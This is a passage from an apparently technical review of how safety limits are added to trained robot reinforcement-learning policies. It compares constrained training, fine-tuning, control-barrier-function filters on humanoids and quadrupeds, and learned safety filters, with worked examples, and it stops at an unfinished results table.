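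Other researchers have applied the idea to recorded data and to new tasks. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a policy that learns only from existing records and takes the budget as an input. Its costs stayed within budget even when the requested budget was higher than any cost in the records. An imitation-learning policy with the same input sometimes far exceeded the budget in that situation. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a policy that takes its own recent history as input, which lets it adapt to new tasks and budgets without changing its weights. Its costs fall as this history grows, so the robot incurs the highest costs while it is still adapting.

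A budget input can't express the warehouse manager's new rule, because the budget only sets how many contacts the policy may have. Training has already fixed what counts as a contact, so even with a budget of zero, the policy would take the middle route, which has no contacts under the old definition.

### Corrected actions and unfamiliar states

A filter can enforce the new rule without retraining, but its corrections may lead to states that didn't occur in training. Suppose the warehouse robot always drove through one aisle at about 1 m/s during training, and a filter now stops it in front of a new pallet. The policy wasn't trained on standing still in that aisle, so it may keep commanding forward motion or turn the robot the wrong way. If the filter's model is right, the robot won't hit the pallet, but it may not reach its goal either. A walking robot could even fall, which a barrier based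 on the distance to the pallet doesn't prevent.

Morton and colleagues warn of this risk for filters that change the commands to a humanoid's joints, but leave measuring it to future work. They expect less trouble when the filter instead changes the reference motion the policy follows, because the policy then usually stays among motions like those it trained on. The mismatch can also arise in reverse. In *CBF-RL*, a policy trained with only the filter reached its goal far less often when Yang and colleagues removed that filter.

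### Fine-tuning and forgotten skills

Engineers can also fine-tune the policy by continuing to train it from its existing weights. This usually takes less data than starting again, but it changes weights that older skills depend on. If all the new runs take place near the pallet, no update corrects a loss of skill near the crate. Researchers call this loss forgetting, and one remedy is to penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks.

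*Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a paper on robots that keep improving themselves, describes a method by Josifovski and colleagues (2025) that first trains a policy under varied simulated conditions and then restricts changes to the policy's important weights, while the estimates of reward and cost remain free to adapt. However, *Who Improves the Robot?* also cites a 2026 finding that reducing forgetting does not reliably preserve safety, and that stronger cost penalties can reduce task success.

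Safety can decline without visibly affecting the task score because violations are rare. If fine-tuning raises the collision rate from 1 to 10 per 1,000 runs, a penalty of 8 per collision lowers the average score by only 0.07. An engineer who checks only the average score would miss the increase.

### Adapting a policy under a cap on losses

Hao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Control-Barrier-Function-Based Algorithm for Policy Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning*, limit forgetting with an explicit constraint. Let θ stand for all the weights of the policy, G(θ) for its expected total loss on the old task, and J(θ) for its loss on the new one. Let G* be the old-task loss before adaptation and c a tolerance. The algorithm minimises J(θ) while requiring that

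G(θ) ≤ G* + c.

It enforces this with the mathematics of a CBF filter, applied to the weights during training instead of to the robot's motion. The barrier is h = G* + c − G(θ), the part of the tolerance that remains. Ordinary training would move the weights in the direction −∇J, along which J falls fastest. The algorithm calculates

η = ∇G·∇J + αh,

which is negative if this step would use up the tolerance too fast. In that case it adds the correction η∇G/‖∇G‖², the smallest change to the step that satisfies the CBF condition. The old-task loss can then approach its cap but not exceed it.

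This guarantee is poorly suited to adding a safety rule because it limits the loss on the old task while allowing violations of the new rule. In the three-route example, the old-task loss is 16 on the middle route and 20 on the long one. With c = 2, the average loss must stay at or below 18, so the robot can take the long route at most half the time if it otherwise takes the middle one. Even at that limit, it averages 0.2 contacts per run under the new rule. Full compliance would require c to be at least 4. The cap also applies to the expected total loss, so it doesn't rule out rare collisions with the original obstacle.

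The barrier argument gives a fixed cap only if c is fixed. The main version of the algorithm recomputes c at every update and only penalizes it, so the cap changes. The proof also assumes exact gradients and continuous updates. Hao, Lu and colleagues describe a safety margin that covers the error from finite steps, but in practice the algorithm also estimates the gradients from samples.

The first tests of the method used two simulated tasks, with 200 episodes of adaptation and five trials each. A policy that balanced a pole on a cart also learned to move the cart to a chosen position, and a policy for landing a spacecraft learned to use less energy, though neither new objective was a safety limit. Both adapted policies still performed their old tasks, and they did better on the new ones than policies trained on a weighted sum of both losses or penalised for differing from the old policy's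 actions.

The test with a four-legged robot is closer to the warehouse problem. The robot already had a policy that avoided one obstacle and reached a target, and the researchers placed a second obstacle, 17 cm in radius, on its usual path. During adaptation, each step within 42 cm of the new obstacle's centre added 10 to the loss. The adapted policy reached the target without touching either obstacle. Hao, Lu and colleagues mention several trials from different starting positions but give no failure rate.

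That policy's only inputs are the robot's own position and heading, so the obstacles' positions are encoded only in its weights. If someone moved the second obstacle by a metre, the policy would have to be adapted again, whereas a CBF filter would need only the obstacle's two new coordinates.

### The case for simply retraining

Retraining may be fast enough that none of these methods is necessary. Modern simulators run thousands of copies of a robot at once. A simulator running 4,000 copies, each making 10 decisions per second, would produce 40,000 steps per second. The 10 million steps that Ray and colleagues used for the Point and Car robots would then take about four minutes, and the 100 million for Doggo about 42 minutes, not counting the time for updating the networks. At that speed, an engineer could retrain the policy overnight with several penalties and random seeds.

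The engineer also has to validate the new policy. Retraining can change behaviour in any state, so tests of the old network don't carry over. Showing a collision rate below 0.1% requires 3,000 collision-free runs. At 1,000 steps each, these take little more than a minute in the same simulator, but 83 hours on one physical robot making 10 decisions per second, excluding time to reset the robot between runs. If the policy runs behind a valid filter, the filter's guarantee covers the retrained policy too, and the engineer can focus the physical tests on whether the filter's model is correct.

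Training on varied hazards from the start can also make some later retraining unnecessary. For a policy trained on Safety Gym's random layouts, a crate in a new position is just another observation. This works for the kinds of hazard the designers included, but not for a new kind of rule, such as the one about loose wrapping. Retraining requires access to the simulator and the reward function, which a company that buys a finished policy may not have. It also takes too long when the limit appears during operation, for example when someone puts a table within reach of a humanoid's moving hands.

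### New tasks under old limits

Often the task changes but the limits stay the same. A constrained policy must then relearn the limits along with the new task, whereas a filter's safe set and permitted actions don't depend on the reward. Lavanakul, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Filters for Black-Box Dynamical Systems by Learning Discriminating Hyperplanes*, tested whether one filter could serve several tasks.

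Their filter is a network that outputs a vector a(x) and a number b(x) for each state x, and permits the actions u for which

a(x)·u ≥ b(x).

A CBF condition is a special case, with a = q and b = −p − αh in the notation used earlier for the crate. As in a CBF filter, the nearest permitted action replaces an unsafe proposal. The network learned the boundary of the permitted actions through either supervised learning or RL. The supervised version learned from simulated examples which actions keep the system inside a known safe set. The RL version had no such set and learned by trial and error, with a reward for staying within the limit.

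The test system was again a pole on a cart, and the cart had to stay within 0.5 units of the centre. The three tasks were to keep the pole balanced for as long as possible, to hold the cart at 0.4, and to move the cart as fast as possible. The last two reward the policy for working close to the limit. For each task, Lavanakul and colleagues trained a new PPO policy behind the same filter.

Policies with the supervised filter had no violations on any task. Policies with the RL filter had far fewer than PPO-Lagrangian, and in many cases none. Both earned about as much reward as PPO without constraints. PPO-Lagrangian learned more slowly, which Lavanakul and colleagues attribute mainly to learning the task and the constraint at the same time with an unstable multiplier.

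Reuse worked less well for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with 16 state variables, whose torso had to stay above a minimum height. Lavanakul and colleagues used only the RL filter because they had no safe set for such complicated motion. Violations were about as frequent as with PPO-Lagrangian. The filter had learned from states that were common during its training, but the running policy visited different ones. A filter that learns from experience can therefore become less reliable when the task changes, as a policy can. A filter derived from a valid barrier avoids this problem because its proof covers every state in the safe set.

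### When the filter has to change too

A filter depends on the machine's equations of motion, so a change in those equations can invalidate it. If a heavy load halves the warehouse robot's braking, the old filter would let the robot drive into the crate. An engineer can update a formula such as d ≥ v²/(2b) by changing the braking deceleration b, but a Hamilton–Jacobi grid must be recomputed and a learned filter must be retrained.

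A new failure set may require a new safe set, even if the machine stays the same. For a second crate, an additional inequality is often enough, provided that it doesn't conflict with the first. But suppose the crate stands beside a fire door, and a new rule forbids the robot to stand still within 2 m of it. The robot is in the narrow aisle, where it can't steer around the crate. At 1.5 m and 1 m/s, it satisfies both the old braking condition and the new rule. It is nevertheless doomed, because it must either stop in the forbidden zone or hit the crate. Reversing doesn't help, since the robot has to come to rest first. The new safe set is

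d ≥ 2 + v²/4,

so the robot has to stop before it enters the zone. The engineer can't find this condition by checking the two rules separately.

Some limits have no valid barrier in the filter's model. Morton and colleagues describe a humanoid that stands still while an obstacle moves towards it. Their filter's model keeps both feet in place, so the robot can lean but not step aside, and when the obstacle comes close enough, no permitted motion avoids it. They add a second barrier, based on a simple model of walking, that determines when and in which direction the robot steps. They consider this safe in most cases but don't claim a firm guarantee.

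## Robot experiments with filters on finished policies

A walking robot usually runs several controllers in a stack. A planner, or a person with a joystick, sends a command such as "walk forwards at 0.5 m/s". The trained policy turns this into target angles for the joints, typically 40 or 50 times a second, and fast motor controllers turn the angles into torques. An engineer can therefore add a limit to a finished policy either above it, by changing the commands it receives, or below it, by changing the joint motions or torques that result.

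A filter above the policy suits limits on where the robot goes, such as "stay 40 cm away from people". Its model only has to describe how the whole robot responds to a command, so a reduced-order model with three quantities may be enough for a robot with 23 joints. The policy still handles balance, and the commands it receives resemble those it trained on. But a command to walk slowly doesn't determine how far the knee bends or how close the hand swings to the hip, so a filter on commands can't limit either. The filter's protection also depends on how well the policy follows commands.

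A filter below the policy can limit torques, joint angles and the distance between an arm and the body. It needs a model of the full body, including the mass of each part and which feet are on the ground. It can also interfere with balance. If the robot trips and the policy throws a leg forward to catch it, a limit on joint speed may slow that leg down.

### SHIELD: a filter on walking commands

SHIELD, which Yang and colleagues tested on the Unitree G1 humanoid, works above the policy. Its model treats the robot as a point on the floor with a heading:

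xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + Δt(uₖ + dₖ).

Here x is the position and heading, u is the commanded velocity (forwards, sideways and turning), and d is the tracking error, the difference between the commanded and actual velocities. The model leaves out the legs, so d has to account for all their effects.

To learn this error, Yang and colleagues recorded about six minutes of walking without obstacles for each walking controller. They used the recordings to train a conditional variational autoencoder, a neural network that generates random samples resembling its training data. Given the last four positions and commands, it produces a range of plausible tracking errors.

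SHIELD uses the average of these samples to improve tracking. If the robot tends to drift left at 0.05 m/s, the filter asks for 0.05 m/s more to the right. It uses the spread of the samples for safety. In the simulation, the barrier function was

h = 10(1 − e^(−s/2)),

where s is the clearance between robot and obstacle in metres. At a clearance of 1.4 m, h is 5, and at 10 cm it is about 0.5.

Because the error is random, no command fixes the next value of h exactly. The filter therefore applies a barrier condition to the expected value:

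E[h(xₖ₊₁)] ≥ ρh(xₖ),

with ρ between 0 and 1. In the notation of the earlier CBF examples, ρ is 1 − αΔt, so α = 1 and 100 decisions per second give ρ = 0.99. Calculating the expectation exactly would take too long on the robot. Yang and colleagues instead calculate h at the average next position and subtract a term proportional to the variance of the error in the direction of the obstacle. They prove that the result never exceeds the true expectation for a single obstacle. A robot that sways more thus has to keep a larger distance.

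### What SHIELD's guarantee covers

The theorem behind SHIELD uses the condition on the expected value of h to bound the exit probability, the chance that h falls below zero at any of the next K steps. It requires a bound σ² on the variance of h at each step and a bound δ on how far h can fall short of its expected value in one step. With m = ρᴷh(x₀) and v = Kσ², the exit probability is at most

e^(m/δ) · (v/(mδ + v))^((mδ + v)/δ²).

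The designer chooses an acceptable risk, and software finds the value of ρ that achieves it. The simulation used K = 10 and δ = 1. If σ² is 0.01 and the robot starts 1.4 m from the obstacle, ρ = 0.9 limits the risk to 2.7%, and ρ = 0.98 limits it to about 0.001%.

To cover longer periods, Yang and colleagues recalculate ρ every K steps and add up the risks of these windows. At 100 decisions per second, a ten-step window lasts 0.1 s, so a minute has 600 windows. If the risk is 1% per window, the total reaches 100% after ten seconds, and the bound is uninformative from then on. A total risk of 1% per minute requires about 0.0017% per window.

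It may be impossible to guarantee such a small risk near an obstacle. With the same σ² and δ, the bound stays above 0.0017% at any clearance below 1 m, even at the strictest setting, ρ = 1, which does not allow h to fall on average. If the standard deviation of h were ten times smaller, the bound would still exceed 0.0017% at clearances below 37 cm. The real risk may be much lower than the bound.

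The theorem also needs correct values for σ² and δ. Yang and colleagues take σ from the largest variation in their data and δ from twice the change in h over one footstep. Six minutes of walking contain 3,600 windows. An event with a probability of 0.0017% per window occurs about once in 60,000 windows, or 100 minutes. If the robot stumbles once an hour on average, a six-minute recording has only about a 10% chance of including a stumble.

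The experiments depart from the theorem in other ways. On the robot, the filter corrected commands 100 times a second but updated its estimate of the error only every 1.2 seconds. At 0.5 m/s, the robot walks 60 cm in that time, so after stepping onto a slippery surface, it may still rely on an estimate made on the previous surface. The proof for the expected barrier covers one obstacle, and Yang and colleagues leave the theory for several obstacles to future work. The formula also treats the obstacle as stationary during each step. If a person walks towards the robot at 1 m/s, the formula omits a drift like the one in the earlier example of a wrong model.

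### Simulation and trials with SHIELD

Yang and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a point robot with random disturbances. The nominal command was always 0.5 m/s forwards, the obstacles were placed at random, and each of the 100 trials lasted 2,000 steps. A higher permitted risk let the robot travel further but led to more violations, as intended. They report that the violation rate stayed well below the permitted level.

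However, the measured violation rate is the share of all steps at which h was negative, whereas the theorem bounds the chance of h being negative at least once in a window. If every trial included one collision lasting 20 steps, the measured rate would be 1% even though all 100 trials failed. A rate of 1% could also mean that 10% of the ten-step windows contained an unsafe step. The simulation therefore shows that the risk setting can be used to adjust the violation rate, but it doesn't test the bound.

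For the hardware trials, Yang and colleagues used the G1's built-in walking controller and a policy they had trained. The robot located obstacles with a laser scanner, and a planner supplied a path around them. With one obstacle and no filter, the robot didn't stay fully clear. With an ordinary CBF filter that ignored tracking error, the robot either collided or, under more cautious settings, took almost twice as long to reach the goal. With SHIELD, it passed the obstacle without contact. The results with several obstacles were similar.

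The robot also walked outdoors among pedestrians. An operator either steered it directly towards people or gave no command and let it move away when someone came too close. These trials show that a filter can change a finished walking policy's behaviour without retraining, using only six minutes of data per controller. But Yang and colleagues do not report how many hardware trials they ran or how many collisions occurred, so readers cannot compare the chosen risk with an observed failure rate.

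### ConstrainedMimic: filters on both sides

ConstrainedMimic, the humanoid system of Morton and colleagues, protects the motion-copying policies TWIST2 and SONIC with one filter before the policy and another after it. The first filter is kinematic, so it uses positions and velocities but not forces. It changes the reference motion, for example to keep the hands clear of the body. The second filter is dynamic and corrects the torques. Both solve quadratic programs with CBF constraints, and they can run at more than 1,000 updates per second on a desktop computer, compared with 50 for the policy.

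The simulations used the arm-crossing motion from the earlier test and a karate chop towards a table, both of which break a limit. Morton and colleagues ran 100 trials for each combination of filters and motion, varying the constraint, such as the height of the table, and playing the motion at half to double speed. Each cell in the table of results gives the result for TWIST2, then SONIC. "Depth" is the largest violation in millimetres.

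| Filters | Arms: frames in violation | Arms: depth | Chop: frames in violation | Chop: depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.6%; 37.7% | 97; 100 | 20.6%; 18.9% | 424; 253 |
| Kinematic | 8.5%; 7.5% | 12; 53 | 12.6%; 7.6% | 100; 65 |
| Dynamic | 0.35%; 1.24% | 0.5; 0.4 | 0.28%; 3.10% | 0.1; 6.0 |
| Both | 0.02%; 0.00% | 0.03; 0.00 | 0.05%; 0.29% | 0.02; 0.25 |

The kinematic filter produces a safe reference, but the policy doesn't follow it exactly, and a fast arm overshoots. The dynamic filter accounts for the arm's inertia and removes most of the remaining violations. The table doesn't report how closely the robot still followed the human motion, which is the task loss a user would care about.

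These simulations had no model error, so an ideal CBF filter would have prevented all violations. Morton and colleagues list the compromises that separate their filter from the theory, including slack variables, corrections made at intervals and motor limits that the standard proof ignores. They acknowledge that many such compromises invalidate the formal guarantee, and they call what remains a "softer" notion of safety.

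Morton and colleagues then repeated the karate chop on a real G1 with TWIST2. In simulation, the dynamic filter alone had been the least restrictive way to stay safe. On the robot, it allowed small violations, particularly during fast motion, because of delays, sensor noise and errors in the modelled friction and masses. Both filters together kept the constraint better. This supports using two filters that fail for different reasons, but the demonstration covers only one motion and one policy, and they don't report a failure rate. They also tested the dynamic filter only with both feet known to be on the ground. During walking, the filter would have to continuously detect which foot carries the weight, and a mistake would make it use the wrong equations of motion.

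### Acc-CBF-QP: a filter on joint accelerations

Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, place their filter entirely below the policy. A joint's angle, like the braking robot's distance to the crate, doesn't respond immediately to the controls, so their filter, Acc-CBF-QP, chooses the joint accelerations and calculates the torques that would produce them. For a joint at angle q with an upper limit q₊, the tightest damping setting that avoids overshoot gives the condition

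q̈ ≤ −cq̇ + (c²/4)(q₊ − q),

where q̇ is the joint's speed, q̈ its acceleration and c a constant. With c = 10 per second, a joint that is 0.1 radians (about 6°) from its limit and turning towards it at 0.5 rad/s must slow down at 2.5 rad/s² or more. Similar conditions limit joint speeds, torques and the distance between parts of the body.

One version of the filter picks the permitted action that least changes the policy's torques, and the other picks the one that least changes the resulting accelerations. On a humanoid, the torque version changed the torques by an average of 2.6 newton metres and the acceleration version by 12.4, but both changed the accelerations by about the same amount. The torque version is therefore the better choice on that robot, where the model of the body was inaccurate.

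Muraccioli and colleagues used a Kinova Gen3 robot arm to measure how much filtering reduced task performance. The arm's policy, which other researchers had trained without safety constraints, moved the hand between two points 20 cm apart. Over ten cycles, the filtered paths differed from the policy's average path about as much as the unfiltered paths did, and any deviation added by the filter was at most 0.5 mm, according to a statistical test. The researchers then started the arm in a configuration different from that used in training. Without the filter, a joint exceeded its limit and the robot shut itself down. Both versions of the filter kept the joint within its limit.

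The harder test used a Unitree H1 humanoid with 19 joints. Its walking policy came from Constraints as Terminations, a constrained training method that may end an episode when the robot breaks a limit. Training limited joint angles, torques and the distance between the ankles. The filter enforced the same limits and added limits on joint speed and on collisions between other parts of the body. Each combination ran on the robot for about a minute. The table gives violations per second.

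| Limit | Policy alone | Filter, torque version | Filter, acceleration version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint angle | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

Muraccioli and colleagues emphasise that the total fell by 92% with the torque version. Nearly all of that reduction is in violations of torque limits, which a much simpler device could also prevent by capping torque at the maximum. The rate of speed violations fell by 24% with one version of the filter and rose by 26% with the other, but these changes may be due to chance, since each figure comes from a single run of about a minute. The fall in the rate of joint-angle violations from 0.02 to zero is also weak evidence, because 0.02 corresponds to about one violation in that minute.

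In simulation, neither version had any violations. The real H1 was more than 8 kg heavier than in its official model. Muraccioli and colleagues corrected the model by hand and added a program that estimates the remaining unexplained forces. The estimate lags when a foot hits the ground, and they consider this lag a likely cause of the speed violations. With such errors, their theorem guarantees only that the robot stays near the safe set, and it doesn't apply when the quadratic program has no solution.

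### Falls

A robot can satisfy every constraint in these filters and still fall over. Muraccioli and colleagues tested this on the simulated H1, running 200 trials per controller at a high commanded walking speed. Each trial ended when the robot fell, violated a constraint or reached 60 seconds. The unfiltered policy lasted a median of 2.6 seconds, with 84% of trials ending when a joint exceeded its limit and 16% when body parts collided. With the filter, the median rose to about 3 seconds and every trial ended in a fall.

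The filter removed the violations but didn't make the robot walk at that speed. The filtered policy lasted longer partly because of the rules for ending a trial, since the unfiltered policy lasted about as long when violations no longer ended the trial. The result is clearly useful for protecting the robot's joints, but it isn't much of an improvement for someone standing beside the robot, which still fell after three seconds of correct joint angles.

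On uneven ground, all controllers lasted a median of 10 to 11 seconds. On this terrain, the quadratic program had no solution in about 5% of cases for the torque version and 11% for the acceleration version. When this happened, the researchers tried either slowing all the joints down or temporarily returning control to the policy with capped torques. Neither made a significant difference to how long the robot stayed up.

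SHIELD's planar model has no state that represents a fall, so its barrier can't prevent one. Yang and colleagues argue that a fall still moves the modelled position by a bounded amount, which the theorem can include in δ. But the model has a 38 cm margin around the robot's centre of mass, and the G1 is 1.32 m tall. If it topples towards a person a metre away, it may hit them even though its centre of mass stays outside the forbidden area.

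A filter can even cause a fall. Morton and colleagues give the example of a robot walking under a bar at head height, which it can avoid by crouching or bending backwards. A CBF accounts for only the current step, and if it starts to push the head backwards, the robot ends up in an unstable pose. A remote operator can choose to crouch, but an autonomous robot would need another layer to make that choice.

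Predictive filters can detect such problems in advance if they simulate the whole body. In *Shield-Loco*, Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues (2026) built one to keep the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, from stepping on objects such as phones and cables. The filter works above the policy and changes where each foot should land. It simulates the robot and its policy together over the next five footsteps. If it predicts a collision, it tries hundreds of alternative sets of footholds and picks a combination that avoids contact and stays close to the original plan.

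In simulation, this filter led to fewer contacts and smaller changes to the plan than a CBF filter and a Hamilton–Jacobi filter, both of which modeled the robot as a moving body without legs. The comparison covered cluttered floors, where a model without feet is at a particular disadvantage. With this filter, the robot still touched an obstacle in about 30 time steps per episode, mostly because a leg swung through an obstacle on its way to a safe foothold or because the policy took extra steps.

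More computation didn't help. When the search ran for six rounds instead of one, planning time rose from about 0.1 to 0.6 seconds, so the robot had already moved by the time a better plan was ready. The number of contacts rose from about 31 to 51. Shirwatkar and colleagues report that all runs on the real Go2 succeeded, but they don't state how many there were, and they claim no formal guarantee. The optimiser ran on an external computer connected to the robot by a cable.

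### Locating the obstacles

Each obstacle's barrier depends on the obstacle's position, and the proofs assume that this position is correct. Shirwatkar and colleagues gave their filter the exact shape and position of every object in simulation and assume that a map provides this information on the robot. Morton and colleagues also assume known obstacle geometry. Both groups therefore tested the filter without the perception system, which is sensible for research but leaves out a likely source of failure in use.

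SHIELD's trials included onboard sensing. The robot grouped nearby laser points into clusters and modelled each as an upright cylinder with a radius of 30 cm, which fits a person standing with arms at their sides. A hand stretched out 70 cm from the body's centre reaches 40 cm beyond the cylinder, which is more than the robot's 38 cm margin. If the clustering misses an object, the filter has no constraint for it, and the calculated risk doesn't include this possibility.

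*Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) compares humanoid safety systems by their source of obstacle data. One system it describes locates obstacles with an Apple Vision Pro headset. The paper's own hardware study uses a colour and depth camera mounted on the robot, and lets a remote operator exclude one selected object from the constraints. The robot has to touch the switch it operates, so a filter that kept its hand away from every object would prevent the task. If the operator selects the wrong object, the filter no longer protects against contact with it. Filters that judge safety directly from camera images don't need a list of objects, but they have to learn what is dangerous.

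### Filtering compared with retraining

None of the hardware studies compares a filter on a finished policy with a new policy trained to respect the same limit. Yang and colleagues compare SHIELD with an unfiltered policy and with an ordinary CBF filter. In separate CBF-RL trials, they trained avoidance into a policy and ran it without a filter on the same model of robot, but the tasks were different, so the results can't show which approach is better. Morton and colleagues compare their filters with the unfiltered policies, which were trained to avoid collisions with the robot's own body but not with the table in the karate chop.

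The H1 experiment comes closest, because its policy was trained with the limits on torque and joint angle. That policy still broke a torque limit nine times per second on the real robot, and the filter stopped this, so a filter can enforce limits that constrained training failed to enforce. But both filtered runs used the constrained policy, so it's unclear whether a policy trained without the limits would have done as well with the filter, or worse because it had never learned to work within them. Muraccioli and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one method of constrained training.

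*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses simulations to compare its own filter, which learns together with the policy, with a CBF filter based on a reduced-order model and with policies trained under a penalty or a multiplier for the same limit. In two small problems, its method earned the most reward among those that had no violations when starting from states where safety was possible. On a humanoid that had to walk while avoiding a protected region, it kept 97% of the unfiltered reward with a safety rate of 99.95%.

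This success doesn't directly apply to filters on finished policies, because the FAITH policy learned how the filter would alter its actions. Zhang and colleagues point out that a fixed policy can do worse than necessary behind a filter, because the filter makes the smallest change at each moment without accounting for the rest of the task. If the warehouse robot's filter stops it in front of a pallet, a policy trained with the filter could have learned to choose another aisle ten metres earlier, which a finished policy had no reason to learn.

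## Filters and certificates learned from data

An analytic safety filter needs equations for the machine's motion and a formula for failure, and many tasks lack one or both. When a robot arm lifts an open bag of sweets, nobody has accurate equations for how the bag folds, and no simple formula converts camera pixels into a distance from spilling. Engineers can instead use data to learn how the machine moves, which states are safe or what counts as failure. Any guarantee then depends on a bound on the learning errors, which many of these methods lack.

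### Learning how the machine moves

A Gaussian process (GP) is a statistical model that predicts an unknown function and gives a range around each prediction, narrow near measured points and wide far from them. A filter can require safety for every motion within the range, much as a robust CBF allows for a bounded drift. The filter becomes less restrictive as more data narrow the range. Guerrier and colleagues place the resulting probabilistic constraints between soft constraints, which only encourage safety, and hard constraints.

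SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015, tunes controllers using a Gaussian process (GP), which predicts a range for how well each setting of the controller's parameters will perform. SafeOpt tries a setting only if the low end of that range is acceptable. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) notes that researchers have safely tuned a quadrotor with methods of this kind, but that the resulting policies suit only one task and the system must be reset between trials.

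Their own method applies the GP to the motion itself, learning the error of an approximate model. Safety here means that the system stays in a region of attraction, a set of states from which the policy always brings it back to a goal state, such as a pendulum standing upright. To find this region, they use a Lyapunov function v, which is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere. If v falls at every step from all states with v ≤ c, those states form a region of attraction.

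The GP's range for the next state gives a range for the next value of v. At each state on a grid, the method takes the top of that range, adds an allowance for the states between grid points, and checks that the total is below the current value of v. Suppose v is 1.0 in some state, the model predicts 0.8 for the next step, the uncertainty adds 0.1 and the grid allowance is 0.03. The worst case is 0.93, so the state passes. With an uncertainty of 0.2, the worst case is 1.03, and the state fails until more data narrow the range.

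In each round, the algorithm picks the policy with the largest verified region, takes an informative measurement that can't drive the system out of that region, and updates the Gaussian process. In an illustrative run, the region reached its full size after 30 measurements. Berkenkamp and colleagues also trained a neural-network policy on a simulated pendulum, and the pendulum never fell during learning.

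With probability at least 1 − δ, every region the algorithm verifies provably lies within the true one. This probability applies to the model, not to individual runs. If δ is 1%, there is up to a 1% chance that the GP's ranges are wrong somewhere, and the policy might then fail every time it starts from a particular state. The proof assumes deterministic motion that changes gradually with state and action, a known Lyapunov function, and an initial policy that is safe near the goal. The grid limits the method to systems with few state variables.

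Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, learn much less about the system. For each safety signal c, such as the temperature in a data centre, a network predicts only how the action u changes the signal in the next step:

c(x′) ≈ c(x) + g(x)·u.

If the signal must stay at or below C, the smallest correction to a proposed action u₀ is

u = u₀ − max(0, (c + g·u₀ − C)/‖g‖²)·g,

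which has the same geometry as the correction for a single CBF constraint. Suppose the temperature is 26°C, the limit is 27°C, and each unit of reduced cooling adds 0.5°C. If the policy proposes a reduction of 3 units, the predicted temperature is 27.5°C, and the layer cuts the reduction to 2 units.

In simulation, this safety layer avoided violations on tasks where reward penalties did not. However, no theorem bounds the error in g, and the formula handles only one active limit at a time. The layer accounts for only one step ahead, so if it monitored only the warehouse robot's distance to the crate, it would brake too late.

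### Learning which states are safe

When a system's dynamics are known but a control barrier function (CBF) is hard to find, engineers can train a neural network as one. The training loss pushes the network's output above zero at sampled safe states and below zero at sampled failure states, and penalises any sample that violates the CBF condition. The condition may still fail at states between the samples.

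RL can also learn the safety value V of Hamilton–Jacobi reachability from recorded transitions, without a grid. One difficulty is that the reachability equation can have several solutions. For a robot that can only stay parked 5 m from a crate, the equation is V = min(5, V). The right answer is 5, but 3 and −1 also satisfy it. A common remedy is to add a discount factor, which changes the equation to

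V = (1 − γ)·5 + γ·min(5, V).

Its only solution is 5. In general, though, the discounted equation gives the exact safe set only as γ approaches 1.

In *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) design a reward for ordinary RL instead of using a special equation. Each safe step earns between 0 and 1, and entering the failure set at step t incurs a penalty of 1/(γᵗ(1 − γ)). With γ = 0.99, the discounted penalty is exactly 100 whenever failure occurs, and the discounted safe rewards before it always total less than 100. The total discounted reward is therefore negative for runs that end in failure and positive for runs that stay safe. The undiscounted penalty grows with t, reaching about 15,200 at step 500, so training needs a limit on episode length.

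The filter executes a proposed action if its predicted total is above a threshold, and otherwise executes the action with the highest total. With exact predictions, a threshold of zero keeps the system safe. Learned predictions have errors and no guarantee, so Sue and colleagues raise the threshold until the filter works. They tested it on a simulated car whose shortest route to the goal crosses a forbidden circle. Without the filter, 1.7% of episodes were free of violations. With a threshold of about 67, all episodes were free of violations over ten runs with different seeds. The average return fell from 46 to 7, still above the 2.8 of an equally safe Lagrangian method. When the filter guarded a separately trained PPO policy, 98.8% of episodes were free of violations.

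They also used the filter on a real silicone limb that bends when electric current heats its wires. The limb had to stay within 30° of vertical, but the simulator used for training had a typical error of about 15°. The filter kept the limb within this limit on the one sequence of movements they describe, but only with a threshold of 90, which made it very conservative.

### Scoring actions instead of states

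A filter based on a CBF needs a model at run time to predict the state to which each action leads, even if the CBF was learned from data. *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this prediction with a learned score Q(x, u) for each action in each state. The filter permits an action if its score is zero or less.

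One of their methods learns from an expert controller that is known to be safe from some starting states, such as an emergency-braking system. It trains Q together with a score q(x) for states, again with zero or less meaning safe, so that

Q(x, expert's action) ≤ βq(x) and q(x′) ≤ Q(x, u),

where β is between 0 and 1. The first condition ensures that a safe state always has a permitted action. The second ensures that every permitted action leads to another safe state.

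A trained network meets these conditions only approximately. If each can fail by at most ε, the filter stays valid after two changes. It permits scores up to (1 + β)ε/(1 − β), and it counts states as safe up to q = 2ε/(1 − β). From any such state, the expert's action scores at most

β · 2ε/(1 − β) + ε = (1 + β)ε/(1 − β),

so at least one action is permitted. After any permitted action, the next state has

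q ≤ (1 + β)ε/(1 − β) + ε = 2ε/(1 − β),

so it is still safe. The designer must tighten the original limits by the same 2ε/(1 − β). In He and colleagues' simulated vehicle, β was 0.1 and ε was 0.083, so the required margin was 0.18, and they used 0.2. With β = 0.9 and the same ε, the margin would be nine times as large.

The weak point is ε. He and colleagues found that 0.083 was enough at all the training samples, and they use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, to extend this to all states with high confidence. But the inequality requires independent samples not used in training, and it limits only the share of states where the conditions fail. If 10,000 fresh samples showed no failures, that share would be at most about 1.2% with 95% confidence, but a policy that seeks reward near the boundary may still visit those states often.

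The main statistical test used a different version of the filter, which learned its scores by RL. This version has no guarantee because its errors could be unbounded. He and colleagues compared it with a filter that used a learned model of the vehicle and a learned CBF. The table gives the share of 141 starting states from which the vehicle avoided every violation.

| Controller | No filter | Learned model and CBF | State-action filter |
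|---|---|---|---|
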